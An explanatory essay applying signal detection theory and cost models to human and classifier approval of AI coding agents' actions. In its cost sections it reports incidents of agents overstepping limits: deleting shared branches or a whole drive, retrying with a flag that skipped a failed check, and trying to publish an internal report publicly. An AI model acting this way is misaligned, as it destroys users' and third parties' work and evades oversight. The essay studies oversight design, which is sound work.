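# Signal detection models of the expected value of a human approval step

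## The approval step as a detection task

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether something is present. It is mainly used to measure separately how well the observer can tell presence from absence and how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. A count of right and wrong answers doesn't separate the two. The theory grew out of work on radar, hearing and sight, but it also applies to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, changing files and using other software. Many agents have an approval step, where a proposed action waits until a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer will sometimes let a harmful action through and sometimes stop a useful one. Whether the step is worth having depends on how often each mistake happens, how common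 harmful actions are, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the AI company's incident log, in which a user asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Some branches exist only on a developer's own machine, while others sit on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. If the agent had instead stopped before the deletion and shown her the command, she would have had to approve or reject it based on that line of text and her memory of what she asked for.

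Approving an agent's actions is a different job from reviewing its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code the agent hands over. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, a sample they did not intend to be representative. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

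A bad action is a proposed action that should not run, given full information. The developer does not have full information, so her decision can have four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is bad** | Hit: the shared branches survive | Miss: colleagues lose branches they were using |
| **Action is good** | False alarm: stale branches stay, and the agent has to try something else | Correct approval: the clean-up goes ahead |

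The bad action is the "signal", so rejecting a bad action is a hit. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the textbook name "correct reject" for the outcome that corresponds to approving a good action, because the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name would mislead at an approval step, where the reviewer has just approved something. Published work on AI oversight varies in what it treats as the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that audit recommendations from an AI assistant, and it counts the rejection of an error as a hit. A negative bias score in that study marks an auditor inclined to reject, whereas in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it marks a person inclined to accept.

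Each row of the table must add up to one, so two numbers fully describe the reviewer's record. The hit rate H is the probability that she rejects a bad action, and the false-alarm rate F is the probability that she rejects a good one. The base rate p, the share of proposed actions that are bad, describes the agent and its work and has to come from another source. Neither H nor F means much alone. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, but someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same hit rate.

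### Two distributions and a threshold

Landy's example is a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and half sees a shape ahead. The theory assumes that the walker combines all of this into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. For the developer, the number is her level of suspicion, based on the text of the command, what she asked for, and perhaps how the agent has behaved for the past hour. Bad actions arouse more suspicion than good ones on average, but suspicion varies within each group, and the two distributions overlap.

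An approver can read a command on a screen clearly and still be unsure which category it belongs to. O'Brien and Feldman illustrate this kind of uncertainty with heights in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, a paper written for NASA. A person told that somebody is 5 feet 6 inches tall knows the height but cannot be sure whether it belongs to a man or a woman, because the heights of men and women overlap.

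Shell commands have the same problem in a severe form. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove build artifacts, which are files the project can regenerate, and then recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What "clean" deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile. It deletes the build folder in one workspace, but the source code and the project's history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command has the same evidence in both workspaces, so she can't tell them apart however careful she is.

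The standard version of the theory gives both distributions the normal, bell-shaped form and the same standard deviation. Take that standard deviation as the unit of suspicion, and put zero at the midpoint between the two means. Good actions then average −d'/2 and bad actions +d'/2, where d' (read "d-prime") is the reviewer's sensitivity, the distance between the two distributions. She rejects whenever her suspicion exceeds a criterion, x. If Φ(a) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a, the two rates are

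H = Φ(d'/2 − x)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − x)

Suppose d' is 1 and the developer is quick to reject, with her criterion half a unit below the midpoint. At x = −0.5, H = Φ(1) = 0.84 and F = Φ(0) = 0.50, so she stops 84% of the bad actions and half of the good ones. After complaints about delays, she moves the criterion to x = +0.5, where H = Φ(0) = 0.50 and F = Φ(−1) = 0.16. She now blocks far fewer good actions, but she lets through half of the bad ones, up from about one in six. Both rates fell because she moved her criterion, while her ability to tell good actions from bad, measured by d', stayed the same.

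The reviewer's sensitivity and criterion can also be calculated from an observed pair of rates, H and F. With z as the inverse of Φ, sensitivity is d' = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is x = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses these formulas to score people who check AI-assisted work. Both of the developer's pairs give d' = 1.

The criterion can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more probable the evidence at the criterion is under a bad action than under a good one. With equal standard deviations, β = exp(d'x). The developer's first criterion corresponds to β = 0.61, so she was rejecting some actions whose evidence was more typical of good ones. Her later criterion corresponds to β = 1.65. The likelihood ratio rises with suspicion, so a threshold on one is always a threshold on the other. β is often more convenient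 because, as Landy shows, its best value depends only on the base rate and on what the outcomes are worth, not on d'.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every pair of H and F that a given reviewer can reach by changing her criterion. It runs from approving everything, where both rates are zero, to blocking everything, where both are one, and neither policy needs a reviewer. If d' is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal and her decisions are no better than chance. As d' grows, the curve bows away from the diagonal. At a false-alarm rate of 31%, a reviewer with d' = 1 catches 69% of bad actions and a reviewer with d' = 2 catches 93%. Showing a reviewer what the command will delete can increase her d' and so move her to a better curve, whereas telling her to be stricter moves her along the same curve.

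The model assumes equal standard deviations for convenience, but this assumption may be doubtful for agent actions. Good commands are mostly routine, whereas bad ones range from a slightly over-broad delete to the upload of somebody's credentials, so suspicion may well vary more among the bad ones. If so, a d' computed from one pair of rates will shift when the criterion shifts, and it will no longer cleanly separate ability from caution. As a remedy, O'Brien and Feldman describe asking reviewers to rate their certainty on a scale of several steps, which gives several points on the curve and makes unequal spread visible.

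### What an accuracy figure conceals

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is the obvious way to score a reviewer and equals pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). Two very different reviewers can have the same accuracy. Ruth and Omar, two hypothetical reviewers, review the same actions.

| Reviewer | d' | Criterion x | H | F | Accuracy if half the actions are bad | Accuracy if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
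| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Omar | 2 | 1.27 | 39% | 1% | 69% | 98% |
| Nobody (approve-all) | – | – | 0% | 0% | 50% | 99% |

Ruth and Omar both score 69% on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad actions. Omar is much better at telling good actions from bad ones, but he misses three in five bad actions because he wants overwhelming evidence before rejecting one. If he moved his criterion to the midpoint, he would catch 84% of the bad actions, with false alarms on 16% of the good ones. A manager who saw only the accuracy figure could not tell that Omar needs a different instruction, while Ruth, whose criterion is already at the midpoint, needs better information.

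Accuracy, in the last column, is a worse measure because when one action in a hundred is bad, it depends almost entirely on how seldom the reviewer interferes. Approving everything unread is more accurate than both of them.

A difference in response bias can also be mistaken for a difference in sensitivity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two hypothetical people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test for faces. Their memories are equally good, with a d' of 2, but the second person says "seen before" too readily, to 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones. According to the encyclopedia, even "percent correct" implies a theory of how people decide, though those who use it rarely notice.

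Experiments with AI assistance have produced this pattern in human participants. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, with different kinds of simulated AI help or none. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present. An evaluation based on accuracy would have missed this change.

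A high hit rate can conceal a rise in false alarms. Chen and colleagues asked five language models to audit an assistant's recommendations, each presented with an account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. As the accounts grew more detailed, pooled hit rates stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but false alarms in the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%, so it was rejecting nearly every recommendation. The tasks always showed the evidence against each planted error, so the near-perfect hit rate is a poor guide to how well the models would catch errors that are harder to see.

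### From radar to the oversight of AI

The idea that a judgement is a noisy measurement is older than signal detection theory. The encyclopedia traces it to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 explained mistakes in comparing weights by random variation in the sensation of heaviness, and to Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 used the same reasoning to scale things with no physical measure, such as preferences. The mathematics of detection came from engineering. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* describes its use in developing radar between 1938 and 1945, to distinguish enemy aircraft from random electrical noise.

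Acoustics Today (2021) places the next step at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there about ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied them to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, extended Tanner's work into a general theory of how people detect and discriminate stimuli. Their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the classic text. The theory gave psychologists a way to ask whether a listener had failed to hear a tone or had heard something and been reluctant to report it.

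Signal detection research moved from faint tones to machinery largely in the 1980s. O'Brien and Feldman cite Sorkin and Woods's 1985 work on automated alarms in control rooms, and describe an experiment of their own that resembles an approval step with an automated adviser. Participants had to judge from four gauges whether a system was working normally or failing. Readings averaged 3 in normal operation and 4 in a malfunction, with a standard deviation of 1.54, so one gauge had a d' of 1/1.54, or about 0.65. The four gauges together had twice that, because d' grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally good sources. An automated expert also gave advice, with a d' that ranged from 0.19, nearly useless, to 2.77. Performance rose ever more steeply as the advice improved, which ruled out participants using only the gauges or only the expert. The data could not show whether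 they combined the two or followed whichever was better.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to the supervision of AI. Laws and guidelines increasingly require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Langer and colleagues argue that reliable error detection is crucial to this. Errors include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, although an output counts as unfair only if it falls short of a standard that somebody has chosen. Sensitivity is how well overseers detect errors. Response bias, measured by the criterion x, is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Langer and colleagues hold that features of the task, the system and the person may affect both.

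Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build this into a wider framework. Overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. For this to work well, the relevant cues must be available, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Cues are less available when information is hidden, late or scattered, and overseers are more likely to miss them when interfaces are poor, time is short or attention lapses. Interpretation depends on factors including experience, technical support, prior beliefs, and the perceived costs of errors and of intervening.

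Gaube and colleagues do not sort these influences into sensitivity and response bias, but we can use the model to propose a division. Availability and noticing affect sensitivity. In the Makefile example, d' is zero until somebody shows the reviewer what "clean" deletes and she reads it. Interpretation affects both sensitivity and response bias. Experience and clearer standards help her tell good actions from bad, whereas her beliefs about how often the agent goes wrong, and about how bad a mistake or an interruption would be, move her criterion. Benk and Miller's results, though limited, fit this division. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

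Willingness to act is harder to classify. Gaube and colleagues treat it as part of intervention, along with authority and skill, and connect it to a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. But in a log of approvals and rejections, a developer who suspects the branch deletion and approves it anyway looks the same as one who was never suspicious enough to reject it, so both appear in the model as having a high criterion.

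## What counts as a bad action, and what each outcome costs

Besides H, F and the base rate p, the model needs three costs: L for letting a bad action run, B for stopping a good one, and k for the review itself. Each cost, like p, is easy to confuse with a similar quantity.

### Losses as differences

L and B compare what happens when the reviewer rejects an action with what happens when she approves it:

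L = loss if a bad action runs − loss if she rejects it

B = loss if she rejects a good action − loss if it runs

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a precedent from medicine, Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In this model, the benefit of treatment is the difference between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the corresponding difference for a patient who does not.

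The subtraction matters because an agent usually does something else after a rejection. In Claude Code's auto mode, where an automated classifier replaces the human approver, a blocked agent learns why it was blocked and looks for a safer path. Anthropic describes the result of a false alarm there as "a single retry", since the agent usually finds an alternative. B is then the loss from a short delay, not the value of the whole task. B is larger when there is no alternative or when the rejection ends the run. If there is no user to ask, auto mode ends a run after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

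After a reviewer rejects a bad action, the agent may find another way to do the same harm. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Neither incident began with a reviewer's rejection, but an agent could respond to a rejection in the same way. If an action would do $1,000 of damage, and the agent does the same damage by an unchecked route after 30% of rejections, then L, the average saving from rejecting the action, is $700. L is somewhat higher if the second route also goes through the approval step, because the reviewer gets another chance to reject it.

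L is also lower when someone can undo the action or catch it in time. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL* that two actions can have the same 20% chance of error although one is a search that is easy to repeat and the other is an irreversible transfer. Their control system sorts actions by how reversible they are and counts what it takes to undo an action as part of the consequence. In a simulation that held the amount of computation equal, 7.0% of runs contained a seriously harmful error, compared with 15.5% when the system could only verify actions automatically. But the simulation assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures, a far higher share than the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught.

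Recovery sometimes fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that was clearing one project's cache and deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not restore their place. L must include that stranger's loss, even though the person approving the action would not bear it. Detecting an error doesn't always stop it, either. An Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending technicians out in error while staff were trying to stop it.

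The definition of "bad" affects both p and L. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the outcome that a treatment should prevent also defines the disease, and the same mistake is possible here. Suppose 5% of an agent's branch deletions go beyond what the user authorised, and one in four of those destroys needed work, at a cost of $800. If "bad" means unauthorised, p is 5% and L averages $200. If "bad" means destroying needed work, p is 1.25% and L is $800. Both definitions give an expected loss of $10 per deletion. Combining the 5% with the $800 gives $40, because it assumes that every unauthorised deletion destroys needed work.

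The first definition suits an approval step better because the reviewer must decide before anyone knows the outcome. "Full information" then means the facts someone could establish at the time, such as what the user meant and what the command will affect.

### What one review costs

The third cost, k, arises at every review, whatever the verdict. It includes the reviewer's time, the interruption to her other work and the delay while the agent waits. It excludes extra work after a mistaken rejection, which belongs to B, and time spent repairing a missed bad action, which belongs to L. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly separates the costs of interrupting and questioning a user from the costs of taking or reversing a wrong action.

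The reviewer's time is worth whatever she would otherwise have done with it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI-generated drafts while other tasks wait. A minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so each minute is worth more as the team gets busier. In their model, the reviewer should check a draft only if its risk of error exceeds the value of her time divided by the product of her skill at finding errors and the loss from an escaped error.

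In one numerical example, making risky drafts more common raised this threshold from 11% to 33%. The reviewer would check a draft with a 20% risk of error at the lower threshold but pass it unread at the higher one. The example uses an idealised queue, but it suggests that k measured on a quiet afternoon will be too low for a busy one. Missed errors can also return to the same team as repair work, which lengthens the queue further.

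### The base rate belongs to a class of actions

An agent has no single base rate because it takes many kinds of actions. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its model Claude rated 998,481 tool calls (an agent's requests to use other software), of which 0.8% appeared irreversible. On a risk scale from 1 to 10, the average was 1.1 for automated system health checks and 6.0 for a group of actions that built hidden ways to leak access keys, though Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were tests. These scores are not estimates of p, but they show that an overall average is a poor guide to a rare and dangerous class.

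Suppose an agent proposes 9,900 file reads, of which 10 are bad, and 100 deletions from a production database, of which 10 are also bad. The pooled base rate is 0.2%, about twice the rate for reads and one-fiftieth of the rate for deletions. If a bad read costs $20 and a bad deletion $10,000, the expected damage is 2 cents per read and $1,000 per deletion. A $1 review therefore costs more than the expected damage from a read, but the pooled average of about $10 per action would make review look worthwhile for every action.

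A class should be as narrow as the information available before the review allows, provided it still has enough cases to estimate p. The command's name may not be enough to define the class. Anthropic notes that uploading the same code can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public.

The share of actions that people reject is pH + (1 − p)F, not p, so it depends on the reviewers as well as on the actions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that the agent presents, but they may reject a plan only because they prefer another.

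Automated filters change p, the base rate of bad actions, for any later reviewer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, handles many actions with lists of permitted commands and isolated environments, so its classifier needs to review only a small share. Claude Code also lets file reads and edits inside the project through unchecked. If the actions that skip review are mostly harmless, p is higher among the remaining actions than among all the agent's actions.

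Screening actions before a person reviews them can greatly change p, the share of reviewed actions that are bad. Suppose 1% of the actions reaching Claude Code's classifier are bad. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 83% of real overeager actions, a figure based on only 52 cases, and 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, p would be about 68% for a person who reviewed only the blocked actions and about 0.17% for a person who reviewed only the allowed ones.

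### When reviewers disagree about what is bad

Some disagreements about whether an action is bad are about facts. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approved or rejected an agent's commands under time pressure. Players were most divided over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a configuration file, and 45.9% approved it. The command exposes credentials if the developer keeps them in that file and is harmless if not, so checking the file would settle the disagreement. Players also blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear build output, 45% of the time.

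Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, chose 125 coding-agent actions, mostly hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), but the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). It labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. The majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

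Turan concludes that there is no single correct label. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the personas had different attitudes to risk by design. The middle label also concerns whether an action needs approval, which is separate from whether the action is bad. Two reviewers can agree that software should be deployed to a test server but disagree about whether the deployment needs approval.

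Human annotators have agreed fairly often on other sets of cases. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators were unanimous about the safety of 70 of 84 actions. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 128 of 160 agent runs in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), and on 85% of a representative sample of phone-agent outputs in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026). Agreement was highest in *LPS-Bench* (2026), at 210 of 216 runs, where two annotators applied a written safety criterion for each case. Both specialized in agent safety, which may also explain some of the agreement. Cursor's experience with its classifier also suggests that clear rules help. When the classifier allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or prompt was usually underspecified.

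A written rule can't remove a real difference in risk tolerance, and that difference affects every number in the model. If every action not labelled safe counts as bad, p in Turan's set is 30% by the pragmatic persona's labels and 64% by the cautious persona's. A reviewer who rejected exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic persona flagged would have a perfect record by that persona's labels, but would have caught at most 38 of 80 bad actions by the cautious persona's. An organisation therefore has to decide whose standard applies before it can measure H or F.

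Plain labelling errors also distort the results, and the direction of the distortion depends on who makes them. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) works through 1,000 cases with 10% of the labels wrong. Its counts, applied to a reviewer, give the following values.

| Labels used to score the reviewer | Apparent p | Apparent H | Apparent F | Apparent d' |
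|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 10% wrong, independently of the reviewer's errors | 18% | 50% | 21% | 0.8 |
| 10% wrong, with the reviewer wrong on the same cases | 18% | 94% | 11% | 2.8 |

Labelling errors that are independent of the reviewer's own errors make her look much worse than she is, mainly because she approved most of the good actions that were wrongly labelled bad. Errors she shares with the labeller make her look much better than she is, and they are likely when the labeller sees only what she saw, since both may think `make clean` is harmless without knowing what it deletes.

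A more radical response is to drop the two-way split between good and bad actions. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) argue that what counts as a signal often varies with context and over time, and they allow an event to be a signal to some degree. An action that half a team would stop could then count as half bad, but L and B would need values for partly bad actions too.

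### Pricing three actions

Severity ratings are not enough to set L. Anthropic has used a scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale ranks harms, but a harm rated 10 may be thousands of times worse than one rated 5. Turan assigns a cost of 50 to allowing an action that should be blocked and a cost of 1 to a needless request for approval. Turan acknowledges that this ratio was a choice, and that it led to the finding that sending almost everything to a person was the lowest-cost policy.

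One way to find the ratio is to ask how likely harm must be before a person would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are four to one against. By the same reasoning, a developer who would stop a branch deletion only if it had at least a 1% chance of being bad treats L as 99 times B.

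The values below are illustrative and put the reviewer's time at $1.50 a minute.

| Action | p | L | B | k | pL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | 0.1% | $20 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Delete branches on a shared server | 5% | $200 | $2 | $1.50 | $10 |
| Pay a $5,000 invoice | 1% | $2,600 | $30 | $4.50 | $26 |

A bad read might expose a password that someone then has to replace. As before, one unauthorised branch deletion in four costs $800. Suppose the bank recovers half of all misdirected payments, at a cost of $200 each in staff time, and the rest are lost. The average loss is then $2,600. Wrongly stopping the payment costs a late fee.

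The last column is the most a perfect reviewer could save per action. For the file read, this is 2 cents, while a review costs 50 cents, so no reviewer could justify the check. Reading a credentials file would need its own row, with a higher p and a much larger L, although the agent may use the same command to open it. For the other two actions, whether a review is worth its cost depends on H and F.

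The loss also depends on what else protects the work. If the server kept deleted branches for a month and restoring them took ten minutes, the $800 loss would become $15. L for the branch deletion would fall to $3.75 and pL to 19 cents, well below the $1.50 that a review costs.

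## When a fallible check is worth having

The branch deletion and the invoice payment both put more money at risk than their reviews cost. But a reviewer prevents only part of that loss, and she causes further losses by stopping good actions. The organisation could also avoid the need for a review by not letting the agent take the action at all.

### Three policies and what they cost

A review has to beat both running every proposed action (approve-all) and running none (block-all). Count the loss as zero when a bad action stops or a good action runs. The expected losses per action are then

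Approve-all: pL

Block-all: (1 − p)B

Review: p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FB + k

The table applies these formulas to two hypothetical reviewers. The developer uses her first criterion again, with H = 0.84, F = 0.50 and a d' of 1. Elena is much better, with H = 0.90, F = 0.05 and a d' of 2.9.

| Action | Approve-all | Block-all | Review by the developer | Review by Elena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | $0.02 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.53 |
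| Delete branches on a shared server | $10.00 | $1.90 | $4.05 | $2.60 |
| Pay a $5,000 invoice | $26.00 | $29.70 | $23.51 | $8.59 |

Blocking every branch deletion costs less than using either reviewer, because a mistaken stop costs only $2. A manager who compared review only with approving everything would miss this and keep both reviewers, since either would save about $6 or more per action. The team could withdraw the agent's permission to delete shared branches and delete them by hand, as long as a standing ban costs no more per good action than an occasional mistaken stop.

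The invoice example gives the opposite result. Although the developer stops half of all valid payments, her review still saves $2.49 per invoice compared with the cheaper default. Elena's review saves $17.41.

Turan observes that designs for approval steps usually assume a person who is always available and always reliable. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes this assumption deliberately, to keep the effects of the routing policy visible, and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work. With a perfect reviewer (H = 1 and F = 0), a review is worthwhile whenever k is less than the cost of the cheaper default. Such a reviewer would make reviewing the branch deletion worth 40 cents more than it costs, but neither the developer nor Elena is accurate enough to justify the review.

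### The break-even condition

Subtracting the cost of review from the cost of each default gives

Gain over approve-all = pHL − (1 − p)FB − k

Gain over block-all = (1 − p)(1 − F)B − p(1 − H)L − k

Compared with approving every action, a reviewer changes the outcome only when she rejects one, so the formula adds value for the bad actions she stops and subtracts value for the good ones. If the baseline is instead blocking every action, only her approvals change the outcome.

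If the review is free, both gains are positive exactly when

H/F > β* > (1 − H)/(1 − F), where β* = (1 − p)B/(pL)

β* is the optimal likelihood ratio, so called because it is also the value of β at which a reviewer should place her criterion. H/F shows how many times more likely she is to reject a bad action than a good one, and (1 − H)/(1 − F) is the same ratio for approvals. Medicine uses these ratios to interpret tests. In *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an exercise test for heart disease is positive in 70% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 4.7, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.35.

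The condition means that each verdict must be strong enough to act on. Stopping an action is right when its probability of being bad exceeds B/(L + B), which is about 1% for the branch deletion. Before any review the probability is 5%, so the default is to block. After the developer approves a deletion, the probability is still 1.7%, which is too high to let it run, so even a free review by her is worse than block-all. Elena's approvals reduce the probability to about 0.6%, which is low enough to let the deletion run, but her review is worth only 80 cents before its $1.50 cost.

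The formulas also limit what any review can be worth. Review gains most when the two defaults cost the same, and its net value is then

(H − F) × LB/(L + B) − k

A review can be worth at most LB/(L + B), which is always less than B, the cost of a mistaken stop. A review that costs as much as a mistaken stop therefore can't pay for itself, however good the reviewer is. This rules out reviewing the source-file read at any base rate, because the review and a mistaken stop both cost 50 cents. The developer's review of the branch deletion is worth at most 67 cents before subtracting the cost of her time, so paying $1.50 for it isn't justified however often the agent errs. Reviews are more useful for actions like the invoice, where both kinds of mistake are expensive compared with the reviewer's time.

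### A reviewer who is right 95% of the time

Suppose one action in a thousand is bad and Elena reviews every action. She gives the right verdict 95% of the time, and her d' of 2.9 is unusually high. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns put the typical d' of common diagnostic tests between 1 and 2 and note that studies rarely report values of 3 or more.

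Per thousand actions, she stops 0.9 bad ones on average and about 50 good ones, so fewer than one in fifty of her rejections stops a bad action. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) gives a milder example, a drug test with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate in a company where 2% of employees use drugs. For every thousand employees tested, 68 test positive, and 19 of those use drugs.

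Whether Elena's review is worth having also depends on L and B. Suppose a bad action does 50 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. Per thousand actions, her review then prevents a loss of 45B by catching bad actions, but causes a loss of 50B through false alarms. The organisation would be 5B better off without her review, even if her time were free. The condition narrowly fails, since H/F is 18 and β* is 20.

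Her false alarms matter most here. If she caught every bad action but still stopped 5% of the good ones, she would only just break even. If she instead kept her present hit rate but stopped only 4% of the good ones, she would gain 5B per thousand.

If a bad action costs 100 times as much as a mistaken stop, her review gains 40B per thousand actions, or 0.04B per action. That is the most the organisation should pay per review. For the branch deletion, where B is $2, the limit is 8 cents, which buys about three seconds of a reviewer's time at $1.50 a minute. When B is $30, the limit is $1.20, which buys 48 seconds.

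### When a verdict changes the decision

With L at 50 times B, stopping an action is right only if the chance that it is bad exceeds 1/51, or 2.0%. Elena's rejection raises that chance from 0.1% to only 1.8%, so someone who was free to decide after hearing her opinion should still run the action. Elena would add no value here as an adviser, since neither of her verdicts changes the best decision, and she does harm only because her rejection stops the action.

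Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove the general result in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Given a person's opinion, the best decision may be better than the one that would have been made without consulting her. The value of consulting her is the average of this improvement over all the opinions she might give, weighted by how likely each opinion is. It is above zero exactly when at least one opinion she might give would make a different decision better.

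In an experiment with chest X-rays, Shah and colleagues found that a radiologist's reading can improve a prediction without improving the decision based on it. They combined an image classifier with readings from five radiologists, each judging five conditions, which made 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. On average, the readings substantially improved the classifier's predictions. When both kinds of error counted equally, readings that improved a prediction more also tended to be more valuable to the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. The researchers then counted a false positive as five times as bad as a missed finding, using the same images and readings. In 18 of the 25 pairings, no reading would then have changed any decision. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97% of the readings had no estimated value.

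These values depend on well-calibrated probabilities. When Shah and colleagues distorted the starting probabilities in a simulation, about half of the cases in which consultation was worthless appeared to have some value. An organisation that misjudges p can likewise see value in an approval step that has none.

The finding that an adviser can be worthless but not harmful is old. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal decision maker never loses, in expectation, by looking at free information before choosing. Whatever the information turns out to be, she can still do what she would have done without it, so she changes course only when the change looks better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

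Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the theorem as comparing acting now with learning something first and then choosing among the same acts. An approval step with a binding verdict removes that later choice, so even a free review can do harm if the rule that turns suspicion into a verdict is badly set, as Elena's is. With the same d' but a higher criterion, she would catch 67% of bad actions, raise false alarms on 0.6% of good ones, and gain 27B per thousand actions instead of losing 5B.

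Related work by David Blackwell in the early 1950s implies that an ideal decision maker would rather hear how suspicious Elena is than only her verdict. The verdict is a coarser version of her suspicion, so it can never support better decisions and often supports worse ones.

The theorem has limits even for people who keep the final choice. Schwarz argues that it has counterexamples. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to people whose probabilities are ranges, and many managers could only place p somewhere between 0.01% and 1%. The theorem also assumes that checking something does not change it. That assumption fails if a user gives an agent riskier tasks because somebody checks its actions, since the review then raises p.

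### Older rules from clinics, factories and firms

Doctors have long used a version of the break-even condition to decide whether a test is worth ordering. Pauker and Kassirer, whose treatment model compares benefit with harm, added the test itself in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one she should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between them. For an approval step, the two base rates are

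Lower: p = (FB + k)/(HL + FB)

Upper: p = [(1 − F)B − k]/[(1 − F)B + (1 − H)L]

Approving everything has the lowest expected loss below the lower rate, and blocking everything does above the upper rate. Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives the formula for the lower rate without k, for a test that carries no risk of its own. Clinical guidance such as MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* still uses the idea.

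A review may be worthwhile only within a narrow range of base rates. If Elena's time were free, reviewing branch deletions would be worthwhile at any base rate between 0.06% and 8.7%. At $1.50 a review, it is worthwhile only between 0.9% and 1.8%. Her $4.50 review of an invoice is worthwhile between 0.26% and 8.3%.

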